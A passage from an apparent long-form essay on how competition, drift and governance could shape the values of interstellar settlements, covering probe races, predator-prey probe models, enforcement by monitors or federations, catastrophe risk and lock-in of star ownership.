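where L is the distance, v₁ and v₂ are the slower and faster speeds, and d is the delay before the faster launch. On the journey above, the faster group could leave up to 98,000 years late and still arrive first.

The winner's values played a part only if they helped make its probes faster. In Sandberg's analysis, a group's probes are faster mainly because it has more resources. If a group turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest as launch energy, and matter converts perfectly into energy, the probes reach √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. A group that needs half its resources for the probes reaches 87% of light speed. A group with twice the resources could build the same probes with a quarter of them, reach 97%, and arrive at the same galaxy about 300,000 years earlier. Sandberg concludes that if each group can see what the other is doing, the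 one with the most resources wins.

This result makes the distribution of wealth before launch very important. It also shows how values could affect the race, because a group that spent half its resources on pleasant lives at home would be delayed as much as a group that never had that half.

An agent that rushed outwards could lose to a poorer one that wanted the same territory but planned further ahead. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes straight to a destination 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival would need about 360 years by the direct route, but can arrive in 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. Gathering for less than seven years would not be enough, and gathering for more than 40 would give the richer group too long a lead. The richer group could also have gathered resources first,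 so Sandberg calls its direct launch a strategic mistake.

### Expanding first and building later

In 2012, Shulman used this kind of planning to argue that civilisations with good values need not lose to those that value only expansion. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at the same time. The Eudaimonians want star systems full of people living rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as they can. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could spread at nearly the Locusts' speed until they reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then use their resources to create happy lives.

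Instructions about what to build after founding a colony would add almost nothing to a probe. Any probe able to found a colony needs a huge store of software, astronomical data and technical knowledge. Shulman suggested that the instructions might add a billionth to this store and slow the probe by a trillionth. On a 5-million-year trip, that would delay arrival by less than three minutes, far less than chance events would.

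The expansion of space limits how far anyone can go, so a handicap of a trillionth cannot build up. Over an unlimited distance even that would matter, because the Locusts would eventually surround everyone else. Shulman added that error correction could keep the instructions intact until they were needed.

Hanson agreed that a group with a large share of the early frontier could keep a large share of the final territory, but it would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and leave its stars unused until they were too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

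Sandberg's calculations support Shulman on how much expanders would have to use up. Dust and radiation limit the useful speed of a probe, and the matter needed to reach that limit is a very small fraction of the matter the expansion can claim. Sandberg therefore expects little waste in most cases. One exception is a race between two groups that have both reached the speed limit. Each may launch extra probes in the hope that one will arrive first, and such a contest could consume any amount of material.

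Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, questions the claim that Eudaimonians can copy everything the Locusts do. He discusses it as the strategy-stealing assumption, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's term for the idea that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can use anyone else's strategies. If burning a whole galaxy would make the next trip 1% faster, the Locusts would burn it without regret. Eudaimonians who did the same would be destroying the resources they had come for.

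Their loss would depend on the number of hops. In the worst case, they would have to burn everything they passed and could build only in the shell of space reached on the last hop. If all hops are equally long and the galaxies are evenly spaced, that shell contains about 70% of the final volume after three hops, 27% after ten and 0.3% after 1,000. Shulman's argument therefore holds up fairly well against this objection if the chain is short. If the chain is long, the argument depends on Sandberg's result that extra burning soon stops making probes faster.

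Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from races that everyone would prefer to avoid. Two groups that want to use the stars later could both gain by agreeing to expand more slowly. The Locusts would refuse such an agreement because burning the stars is itself their goal.

Agents with good values could be at a disadvantage in other ways too. Carlsmith's examples include moral rules against lying or stealing, a need to protect frail biological humans, and reluctance to use a profitable method that causes suffering. A group that doesn't care whether its descendants share its values would also spend fewer resources on error correction and supervision. Most of these disadvantages arise during the expansion, so a group could not avoid them by waiting until later to create happy lives. A group that refused to make workers that suffer, for example, would have to do without them from the start.

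After the talk, an audience member suggested that a civilisation could allow all values except the Locusts'. Carlsmith replied that this would help if few other values had a competitive advantage, but that someone would need to check each kind of disadvantage. He also doubted that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and A can beat B, and B can beat C, even though C beats A. A commenter thought there was about an 80% chance that settlers could defend their territory with few resources, and so expected that leaving the Locusts completely unchecked would reduce the future's value by only about 20%.

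Even a world full of Locusts might keep some things that people value. Carlsmith points out that Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and that consciousness may come with any such mind. He is less confident about pleasure or kindness to the weak, because intense competition for one thing tends to break its connection with everything else. Millidge is more hopeful in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, where he argues that human values came from the competition that produced complex life.

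*When does competition lead to recognisable values* offers the reply that sufficiently capable agents could work out when to act like friends without caring about friendship. Evolution may have produced real friendship in humans because their ancestors could not calculate the benefits of cooperation in every case. Frontier colonists with much better judgement might not need the feeling.

### Selection within and between civilisations

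*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a forum post by Buhler, separates competition among the members of one civilisation from competition between civilisations. Within a civilisation, agents whose values help them survive, copy themselves and expand may gradually come to control most resources. Between civilisations, those that care most about expansion get more territory, even if none of their members ever change.

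Buhler expects competition within a civilisation to affect values much more than competition between civilisations. One civilisation can contain many competitors over many generations, whereas the civilisations that meet in space might be few and might have competed only once. This would not hold if an early event fixed a civilisation's values, because only competition with other civilisations would then remain.

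Buhler considers it obvious that some values encourage expansion more than others, but is much less certain how much this matters. Shulman replies that agents with very different aims would all have reason to claim territory first, which Buhler calls the "convergent preemptive colonization argument". Buhler thinks this argument is quite open to challenge, but accepts that the strength of selection may depend heavily on which values are competing.

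One commenter thought selection between civilisations was extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak. Strong pressure would require many different agents to compete for a long time, with the winners gaining influence at each stage. Another observed that if everyone can travel at almost the speed of light, a civilisation with only a mild wish to expand would spread about as fast as one that cared only about expanding.

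A third commenter described a case in which delay would not help. Suppose the only route to the most advanced technology requires covering half of a civilisation's planets with computer chips. A civilisation that found this abhorrent would fall behind others that were willing to do it. If there were several routes, it could choose one that its values allowed. Nobody knows how many routes there are, so nobody can say how many sets of values this competition would rule out.

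Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per area of land. Larger farming populations took over territory until nearly everyone farmed, although probably few people would have chosen this outcome. Assadi thinks space settlement could go similarly if agents that wanted resources for anything except reproduction were gradually outcompeted.

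Many present-day practices survive even though they seem to be a competitive disadvantage. Assadi suggests this may be temporary. Technology now changes so fast that a successful institution may become outdated before it can replace its rivals. If technology stopped improving, as Hanson assumes it eventually will, successful institutions would have much more time to replace their rivals.

According to Assadi, a world government, strong cooperation among many groups, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent an evolutionary future. If such a future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

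P(no government) × P(no cooperation, given no government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who gave each of these failures a 50% chance would get an overall probability of at least 12.5%. To get down to 0.1%, they would need to be 90% confident at every step that the safeguard would exist even if the earlier ones had failed. Assadi argues that people should not dismiss the possibility unless they are very confident that at least one safeguard will exist, though he doesn't defend any particular estimate.

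The weak point is the assumption that only these safeguards could prevent an evolutionary future. Even without them, an expansion that reached nearly every star in two or three generations might give competition little time to change anyone's values. But that would protect only the values the launching groups already had, which competition on Earth could have shaped.

Assadi also considers groups that compete hard until they are safe and then pursue their own aims. He notes that they would have to be willing to give up present consumption for benefits in the far future. Hanson had said much the same of Shulman's Eudaimonians.

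### Probes that prey on other probes

Competition could also favour probes that attack other probes. In Forgan's *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019), some probes mutate and begin to use others as raw material, which may take less energy than mining. Forgan asks whether this could explain why humans see no probes. It also matters for values, because the mutants have abandoned their makers' instructions and the outcome shows whether any probes that still follow them remain.

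Let U be the number of unchanged probes at a star and M the number of mutants. Leaving out travel between stars, Forgan's equations are

dU/dt = bU(1 − U/K) − cUM

dM/dt = eUM − mM

Unchanged probes multiply at rate b until they approach K, the most the star can support, and mutants destroy them at a rate set by c. Mutants multiply only by consuming unchanged probes, at a rate set by e, and they die at rate m.

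Forgan runs these equations on a network of 500 stars, with probes moving between neighbours. In his basic case, each star could support 20,000 unchanged probes. The mutant population is steady when eU = m, which happens at 1,000 unchanged probes. The first equation then gives about 430 mutants. Both populations at first rise and fall in cycles of about nine million years, then settle near these numbers. When growth rates differ from star to star, the cycles continue. With very little travel between stars, the galaxy takes 200 to 400 million years to settle.

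Faithful probes become much rarer in this model but survive, because mutants starve if they eat too many of them. Forgan concludes that predation cannot explain why humans see no probes, because too many would remain.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, change one assumption and get a very different result. They argue that a mutation is unlikely to make a probe unable to use ordinary material, so mutants should be able to multiply without prey. If g is their growth rate from ordinary material, the second equation becomes

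dM/dt = eUM + (g − m)M

The paper also includes a small, steady flow of unchanged probes into the mutant population and leaves out the limit K. As long as g is greater than m, the mutants keep multiplying no matter how few unchanged probes remain. In the main example, g is 0.95 and m is 0.2, so mutants grow at a rate of at least 0.75. Once M passes about 2 in the model's arbitrary units, the unchanged probes start to decline and then die out, while the mutants keep growing exponentially. This happens even if the mutation occurs only once.

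The model leaves out geography, which makes it too easy for the mutants to win. Wiley had pointed out that unchanged probes spread from home in every direction at top speed. A mutant that appears behind them travels no faster and also has to stop to build copies, so it can't catch the probes at the frontier. In an endless space, mutants could take over the interior while the original aims survived at the frontier. A galaxy is finite, though, and the original probes would be in danger once they ran out of new stars, unless occupied stars were easy to defend.

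Chen and colleagues advise designers against a code that stops a probe from gathering resources when it no longer recognises the original probes as its own kind. Such a code would link recognition to feeding, so one mutation might affect both and produce a predator that ate only the original probes. The total population would then rise and fall or level off. Without the link, mutants would be more likely to use ordinary material too, and the number of probes would keep growing exponentially.

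That advice suits designers who want as many probes as possible. Founders who want to preserve their values would prefer fewer probes with the right aims, and would consider it a failure if probes with mutated values filled the galaxy.

### When selection is strong, weak or absent

Selection requires agents to differ in their values, pass those values on, and expand at different rates because of them. If any of these is missing, there is no selection on values, however fierce the competition. Where all three are present, the strength of selection depends on the circumstances:

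| Circumstance | Stronger selection | Weaker selection |
|---|---|---|
| Variety at the start | Many independent groups with different aims | One group, or many with the same aims |
| Inheritance | Offspring reliably keep their parents' values | Values often change at random |
| Length of the chain | Hundreds or thousands of short hops | Two or three long jumps |
| Cost of the values | They slow growth or rule out useful methods | Agents can postpone acting on them |
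| Useful speed | Extra resources keep making probes faster | Everyone soon reaches the same limit |
| Unclaimed stars | The first to arrive takes everything | An enforceable agreement divides them in advance |

Over the 1,000 generations in Barlow's plan, selection would be strong if the outposts became independent and their values varied. If the outposts all remained exact copies, there would be no differences to select between. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan has only two or three generations, so small advantages in reproduction would hardly change the proportions of different values, but large differences in launch speed could still decide who got each galaxy.

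Permanent settlements behind the frontier have more time, and they no longer gain by expanding faster once their neighbours hold every nearby star. Hanson thinks selection within these regions might eventually favour some kinds of settlers over others, but his model doesn't predict which.

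## Keeping distant settlements under common rules

Founders who dislike where drift or competition might lead could try to hold all their settlements to common rules, but they would have trouble enforcing them. In an essay for Nautilus, Torres (2018), a writer on existential risk, uses the example of Gliese 581, a nearby star 20.4 light years away. If settlers there broke a rule, Earth would hear of it 20 years later, and a ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would take another 82 years to reach them, arriving about a century after the offence. Troops already living there could act sooner, but a reader of Hanson's post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* pointed out that their replacements and supplies would take generations to arrive, and asked why they should obey a distant authority.

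### Advice, monitors and built-in limits

The mildest measure is to keep sending advice. In Barlow's plan, each colony reports to the one that launched it and receives updates in return. Radio might be too slow for a full upgrade, so he imagines "fast packets", small probes that carry data between colonies at a tenth of the speed of light. Updates let the founders correct mistakes they made before launch, if the colonies maintain their receivers and are willing to listen. Barlow concedes that updates would also make the colonies more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses. If a colony near Earth accepted a forged update, it could pass the forgery on to every colony descended from it.

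The founders could require a colony to consult them before making an irreversible decision. For example, a probe that found complex life would report it and await instructions from Earth. This lets the founders decide hard cases, but a probe 1,000 light years away would wait 2,000 years for a reply. Barlow would relax the rule if more than 90% of systems had complex life, because the expansion would otherwise stall.

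Founders could also send enforcement with the settlers. In comments on Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Lukas Finnveden and another reader suggest AI monitors that travel with people and stop them from breaking certain laws. A monitor on the spot could act at once and keep the rules in force even if the settlers' values changed. However, the settlers would live under permanent surveillance by a machine they might be unable to remove, even if its rules were mistaken. The scheme fails if the settlers disable the monitor or if its own aims drift, so the monitor would need regular checks against a stored original.

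A limit on reproduction requires less judgement than a monitor does. Barlow suggests building software constraints deep into the system to limit how many probes a factory may build or how many generations may follow the first. A cap on generations restricts distance much more than numbers. Ten generations of 100-light-year hops reach only about 1,000 light years, but if every colony founded ten others and there were enough stars in range, the eleventh generation alone would contain 100 billion colonies. The cap works without messages from home, and it also limits drift, because no colony is many steps from the founders. As with Ellery's cap, the founders give up everything beyond the last generation and must protect the counter. If they left themselves a way to raise the limit later, someone else might use it too.

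Most probes may not need to reproduce at all. In a later phase of Barlow's plan, each colony that continues the expansion launches about ten complete probes. It also sends explorers to the other stars in its area. These explorers lack the equipment to build a factory and eventually run out of fuel. A complete probe follows only if an explorer finds something interesting. This would cut the number of full replications by a factor of about 1,000, from about 400 billion to 400 million. If one replication in a billion produced a probe that spread without limit, the original plan would produce about 400 such probes, while the reduced plan would have about a one in three chance of producing any.

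Human settlements are harder to prevent from founding new ones, because a settlement that can keep everything its inhabitants need in repair for centuries probably has most of the industry needed to build another ship.

### A few shared rules and much local choice

Founders could instead enforce a short list of rules everywhere and leave everything else to each settlement. Ord writes in a comment on Stone's post that he has long thought humanity should bind its settlements to a common constitution. This constitution would forbid hostile acts against other settlements, advanced weapons that could be used for them, and improper seizures of new territory. In *Brightening the Skies*, the planetary scientist Crawford (2022) favours a similar division of powers based on subsidiarity, the principle that a central government handles only what lower levels cannot. A settlement could then choose its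 own religion, economy and family life as long as it left its neighbours alone.

Choosing what goes on the list means choosing between values. If it covered only attacks on outsiders, a settlement could torture its own members. A longer list would prevent more harm but leave less freedom. Another commenter on Stone's post, Aviel Parrack, suggests enforcing definitions of "catastrophe" and "tyranny" that people could amend as cultures change. This would avoid making early mistakes permanent. However, an amendment would reach settlements at very different times, so they would live under different versions of the law until it had reached them all.

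Even a short list of rules needs someone to interpret it. Suppose the rules forbid weapons that can reach another star, and a settlement builds a giant laser to push its ships. A neighbour fears the laser could burn its habitats. If the only court is 50 light years away, a ruling takes at least a century.

The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* predicts that authority will move into the systems that settlements depend on, such as docking permissions, access keys that expire and software that acts on sensor readings. People elsewhere would verify the decisions later. The article leaves open who would audit such a system, who would hear an appeal when the data were late or incomplete, and who could complain when an automatic decision protected the system but harmed a person.

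Each possible judge has a weakness. A local judge can rule quickly, but judges in different places could come to interpret the same words differently, as the agents at Vega and Altair did. A central court is consistent but slow. Neighbours can inspect the laser within decades, but they have their own interests.

Rules leave less to interpret when a machine can measure compliance. For example, a cap on the power of any single beam is much clearer than a ban on hostile acts. It is also cruder, because a cap low enough to rule out weapons would probably rule out ship-pushing lasers too.

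### Why a world government might ban settlement

Hanson thinks in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that a government that cared enough about its rules might not let settlers leave. Humans have enforced norms on one another for at least a million years, and their organisations keep growing in size and scope, so he expects much stronger global governance in the coming centuries. Many people already want such governance to restrain economic competition, population growth or changes in values. Hanson also expects artificial life to speed up natural selection within a few centuries, which would make these problems more pressing.

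Independent colonies would threaten such a government's solutions. Their populations could explode, their values could drift, and their industries could outcompete those at home. They would also lower the status of the central government's leaders. Yet waiting for central approval would paralyse a distant colony, and giving colonists an equal part in government would slow it down for everyone. If a single lineage escaped control and kept expanding, it could undo the government's success everywhere else. Hanson concludes that the authorities may be strongly tempted to ban interstellar settlement beyond some manageable distance.

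The post is partly an appeal for new science fiction, and as an illustration Hanson speculates that aliens behind UFO sightings are enforcing such a ban. His argument about human governments doesn't depend on that idea. He returned to the argument in *Our Likely Future Filter*, where he describes a stable, restrictive world government as the main remaining obstacle to humanity becoming a civilisation visible from far away.

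The problem of a single escape grows quickly with the number of settlements. If each of N independent settlements has a probability p of escaping control, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ:

| Settlements | If each has a 0.1% chance | If each has a 0.001% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

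If each settlement is 100 times more reliable, a government can have about 100 times as many settlements for the same overall risk. That helps a government with a few thousand settlements much more than one with billions.

The formula assumes that escapes are independent. If every settlement had an identical monitor and could escape only through a flaw that all the monitors shared, the chance of any escape would stay at 0.1% however many settlements there were, but that flaw could let all of them escape.

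A rebel colony that dies out within a century changes little. But if it keeps founding new colonies at top speed, pursuers might never catch up. Enforcers who already held the surrounding stars could contain it, which is a reason to send them out before the settlers.

A ban leaves fewer places to watch, but it has to hold for a very long time. If settlers had a 0.1% chance of escaping each century, the chance of at least one escape would reach 63% after 100,000 years. One reader of Hanson's post doubted that any tyranny could prevent every escape, since thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea. An interstellar launch would probably be harder to hide than a border crossing, because it needs so much energy. Hanson adds that a civilisation that banned expansion would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met one that had not. He thinks such a meeting is perhaps a billion years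 away, and doubts that a danger so distant would outweigh a government's more immediate concerns.

### Bringing resources home

A government could also use distant stars without settling them. Arb Research's *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System* starts from the premise that no government in the solar system could rule colonies for long beyond, at most, the closest handful of stars. A government could instead send machines that extract energy and materials and ship them back, but are unable to found a self-sufficient society. It would keep direct control of the resources, and no independent civilisations would arise that might go to war with one another. The author had no scientific background and wrote the piece after a couple of days' thought, though a colleague with aerospace expertise saw no reason why the plan couldn't work in principle.

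Transport would take a lot of energy or a lot of time. Accelerating hydrogen to 10% of light speed takes about 70% of the energy that fusing it into helium would release, and slowing it down at the other end may take more. Accelerating it to 1% of light speed takes less than 1% of that energy, but a shipment from 100 light years away then takes 10,000 years to arrive. The plan therefore makes sense only for a government that expects to last that long.

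The machines would probably also be worse at defending themselves than a large settlement. Arb Research considers the plan especially attractive if the machines can copy themselves to reach more stars. Self-copying would bring back the problem of a single escape, because one faulty machine could start a lineage that kept the resources for itself.

How much a government would like the plan depends on its motive. A colony it can't govern is useless to a government that wants power. If the government wants as many happy lives as possible, settlements are more efficient because they use resources where they find them. It might still keep everything at home for fear that the settlers' descendants would stop caring about its goals. A reader replied that it may become possible to lock values in permanently, and the author agreed that this would weaken the incentive to stay in direct control.

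That reply works for a government that cares only about how people use the resources. Rulers who want to hold the resources themselves would also need settlers whose permanent values include obedience to them. Keeping everything at home doesn't protect a government's goals from its successors, who could change their values too.

### Would different values lead to war?

Torres argues that independent settlements would find it extremely hard to avoid fighting. Natural selection and technological changes to bodies and brains would produce new species, while separation would produce new languages, religions and political systems. These groups would understand one another less and less, and some might doubt that others were even conscious.

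Mistrust could then lead to what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. One group arms to defend itself, its neighbour takes this as preparation for an attack and arms too, and war becomes more likely even if both want peace. Within a country, a government can step in, but a cosmic government would respond too late. Threats of retaliation might not work either, because a victim with billions of possible attackers might not know whom to punish. A settlement that merely feared a future attack could therefore have reason to strike first.

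Torres drew on the work of the political scientist Daniel Deudney. According to Crawford's summary of Deudney's 2020 book *Dark Skies*, Deudney fears wars over resources in space, colonists who turn asteroids into weapons, and post-human descendants who might cause humanity's extinction. He also thinks threats from space could push a free world government on Earth into tyranny. He concludes that humanity should not colonise other worlds even if it becomes able to.

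Deudney's dangers are most plausible within the Solar System, where the distances are short. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a forum post, quotes his warning that energy beams could cross the inner Solar System about as quickly as missiles cross the Earth, and his admission that greater distances would rule out such a rapid attack. The post also questions the motive for war, since countries that have almost nothing to do with each other, such as Bolivia and Bhutan, do not fight. Torres could answer that settlements might fear each other's weapons even if they never traded, but that argument requires weapons that work between stars.

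The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in reconnaissance, supplies and the ability to concentrate their forces. If they were losing, they could destroy everything in their system except the star, leaving little to plunder. Attackers would also have easier options, because billions of stars would still be free even if settlers had claimed 99% of the galaxy.

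Finnveden gives another reason to expect defence to be easier than attack. To destroy something from far away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a small target that can move unpredictably. If the target is a habitat 10 light years away, the attacker sees where it was 10 years ago, and a beam takes another 10 years to arrive. In those 20 years, ignoring the pull of its star, a habitat that accelerated at a ten-millionth of Earth's gravity could move 200 million kilometres, farther than the Earth is from the Sun. This wouldn't protect a planet, which can't dodge, or stop a probe that attacked at close range.

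Ćirković also calculates that a weapon able to pull the galaxy's stars apart would need more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns would release. Even then, the destruction would take at least tens of millions of years. This makes weapons that destroy whole galaxies less plausible, but Torres's argument requires only weapons that can destroy one settlement at a time.

His claim that societies will lose the aggression biological evolution gave them once they move beyond it is less convincing. Competition for territory could still favour aggressive machines, and a security dilemma can arise even between groups that are not aggressive. The ease of defence answers that dilemma better, because a settlement that no one can conquer has less reason to strike first.

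Ćirković thinks that even fanatics would find it easier to spread their ideas by radio or software than by invasion. That makes war less likely, but it would not reassure founders who want their settlements' values to last, since a persuasive broadcast could also change those values.

Ćirković also objects that Torres's case against diversity would apply on Earth, where technology will probably produce very different kinds of people who live much closer together. In his view, the worst crimes in history came from attempts to impose uniformity. The comparison with Earth is limited because governments here can respond to a conflict in hours or days. Ćirković accepts that distance would have at least some of the effects Torres describes, but only when it causes delays of millennia or more. He considers delays within the Solar System trivial and compares delays of years or decades to those of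 ancient empires.

If defence is as easy as Parrack believes, it would also protect settlements that mistreat their own people. He imagines a civilisation that discovers a distant society practising endless torture and sends ships to stop it, but the ships can do nothing. A rule against torture would then have to be in force before a settlement became strong enough to resist.

### Crawford's federation

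Crawford agrees with Deudney that expansion without government would be dangerous, but he thinks institutions can reduce the danger. He argues that humanity will need a federal world government to deal with problems on Earth, and that the same government could grow to include colonies in space. Every colony would belong to the federation from its founding, so none would become the outside threat that Deudney fears. The federation would also guarantee individual rights, which would make it harder for local rulers to become tyrants.

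His model is the United States, which began with 13 states and added 37 more within a structure that guaranteed each one a republican government. He calculates that the Solar System is not too large for such a structure. A message takes up to 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto, whereas one from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787.

The comparison doesn't hold for settlements around other stars. A delegate on Earth from even the nearest star would always vote on news from home that was more than four years old. Crawford acknowledges that the American system had a civil war, but argues that federation prevented many others. The federal government won that war with an army, and an army travelling at a quarter of light speed would take 17 years to reach the nearest star.

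Crawford also notes that the American colonists had a sense of common identity before they wrote their constitution. He hopes that seeing the Earth from space will help create a common identity for humanity. Settlers whose ancestors left Earth thousands of years earlier might not share it.

### When one settlement could destroy the rest

Stone worries that, even without war or hostility, an event that begins in one place could destroy a whole galactic civilisation. One example is self-replicating machines that hunt down life. Another is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and tear matter apart. He guesses there is a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible. He argues that, given enough settlements and time, someone will almost certainly set off such an event, either by accident or to end vast suffering. He would ban interstellar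 travel until humanity had a system of government that could prevent this.

That system would have to spread with the settlers or ahead of them, and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would also need to know every route to disaster, watch for all of them and be strong enough to stop anyone. Stone acknowledges that some of these requirements amount to a description of God, and that the whole system sounds authoritarian.

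In his comment on the post, Ord offers a simple model of the trade-off. In each century, every planet has a 10% chance of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying all the others too. Survivors can resettle any planets that are lost, so civilisation ends only if every planet destroys itself in the same century or if one planet destroys everything:

| Planets | All destroy themselves | One destroys everything | Total risk per century |
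|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 63% | 63% |

The risk is lowest with six planets. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but with them a civilisation would be in greater danger than on a single planet only if it had more than 100,000 planets. To keep the total risk across 100 billion settled systems at 1% per century, each system could have only about a one in ten trillion chance per century of causing the disaster.

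Such a disaster would be inevitable, as Stone claims, only if the risk stayed above some fixed level. Ord points out that a civilisation could survive indefinitely if it kept reducing its risk by a constant fraction each century. For example, if the total risk began at 1% per century and fell by a tenth every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 90%. While the number of settlements grew, each one would have to become safer even faster.

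The argument also needs at least one threat that no one can defend against. Stone believes that attack will eventually beat defence, though he says most people he has discussed this with disagree. Finnveden thinks an advanced civilisation could probably find and destroy hostile replicators before they became powerful enough to end it. He adds that Stone based his estimate for vacuum decay on a survey that gave a much lower chance than Stone's of anyone being able to cause it. Stone replies that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden answers that physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

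Ord suggests that humanity could reduce the danger by giving almost no settlements the power to cause such a disaster. Some could be uninhabited machines that gather energy. In others, people could live with simple technology, or in virtual worlds that gave them no way to affect anything outside. Those people could hold any values they liked without endangering other settlements. But the inhabitants of a virtual world would depend completely on the machines that maintained it, and could do nothing if the machines' aims drifted.

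## How settlement can fix who holds power and which values last

A government that lets settlers leave without common rules may never get another chance to impose them. If two groups launch probes in opposite directions at 99% of light speed, no probe launched later at the same speed can overtake them. A radio message sent a year after the launch would take about a century to catch up, and it would change nothing unless the probes obeyed it.

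### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in*, written for Forethought by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in by how much uncertainty remains about the future. An important feature of the future is locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards.

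Global value lock-in is defined by the same test, applied to values. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt others. These probabilities are the ones a very well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilisations, so people could live through a lock-in without noticing it.

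Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Whether something meets that definition depends on whose ability to change it counts. If a dictator's own ability counts, laws that he could repeal tomorrow but never will are not locked in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would still call them locked in. They accept as a drawback that their definition treats a ruler's rash decision the same as the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to new arguments.

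Their definition of lock-in covers any important feature of the future, so dispersal can count as lock-in too. In their example, many independent groups send waves of colonists in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently impossible. Nobody can then make a decision for everyone, even if no group has fixed its own values.

Settlement could therefore end in three different ways:

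| Outcome | What has become permanent | Is it a global value lock-in? |
|---|---|---|
| One set of values everywhere | The values of every powerful actor | Yes |
| A patchwork of fixed values | The values of each territory | Yes, if few of the values that were once possible survive |
| A patchwork that keeps changing | Only the lack of a common authority | No |

A patchwork of settlements with changing values could slowly become fixed without anyone planning it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if a society has some steady chance of entering a stable state each year, it will probably enter one eventually. Suppose each settlement has a 1% chance per century of fixing its values permanently. Half of the settlements would have done so after about 6,900 years, and all but about one in 23,000 after 100,000 years.

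### How a first allocation could last

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how settlement could permanently divide space among different owners. This depends on defence dominance, which means that territory is much easier to hold than to take, so even a weak owner can keep what it has.

Conquest has been a major cause of political change. Past defensive advantages, such as those of castles and trenches, lasted only until someone invented a way to overcome them. But a civilisation might reach technological maturity, the point at which it has discovered all the major technologies. If star systems were still easy to defend then, no new weapon would change that. Owners might sell or give away some of their systems, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one.

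This step fixes who owns the stars, but a settlement could hold its star for a billion years and still change its values every century. MacAskill therefore adds that owners might preserve their values by living indefinitely, designing heirs who share their views, or handing power to AI systems that can consult a stored original.

He thinks the first allocation could come soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress because, like Armstrong and Sandberg, he expects that launching the craft would take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours.

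At the start, the owners wouldn't need a perfect method of staying in power. MacAskill describes a government that can probably survive for 10 years, uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, then for another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". As in Ord's argument about disasters, this works only if the risk in each period keeps falling quickly enough. If the government had a 10% chance of losing power in every period, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, its chance of never losing power would be about 81%.

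### Three ways to divide the stars

MacAskill considers allocating star systems by first arrival, by auction or by a principled rule. Suppose a company, a rich country and a populous country all want the same 1,000 systems. Under first arrival, the company would get them all because it has the fastest probes. If all three spent the same fraction of their wealth in an auction, the wealthiest would get the most. A rule that gave every living person an equal share would give the most to the populous country.

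| | Share of wealth | Share of population | Systems by first arrival | Systems by auction | Systems by equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 10% | 1% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Rich country | 70% | 19% | 0 | 700 | 190 |
| Populous country | 20% | 80% | 0 | 200 | 800 |

Each method turns a different present advantage into a share that could last for billions of years. An auction also favours those who care most about distant stars. If the company spent ten times the fraction of its wealth that the other two spent of theirs, it would get about 526 systems instead of 100.

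Equal shares seem fairer, but they require deciding who counts. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill asks about future generations, digital people and people who don't want to own a distant star. If digital people had equal claims, a group could increase its share by copying its members. If half the owners in the populous country sold their systems to the rich one, the rich country would have 590 systems. MacAskill also asks whether owners should be free to create beings that suffer terribly, and how many systems people should leave as nature reserves. He says he has no good answers.

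Without an agreement, he thinks it reasonably likely that whoever seizes a system first will keep it. An auction or a rule would have to be in force before the first probes left, because defenders would have the advantage over attackers, even if they had taken the system without any right to it.

### Could anyone hold a star system forever?

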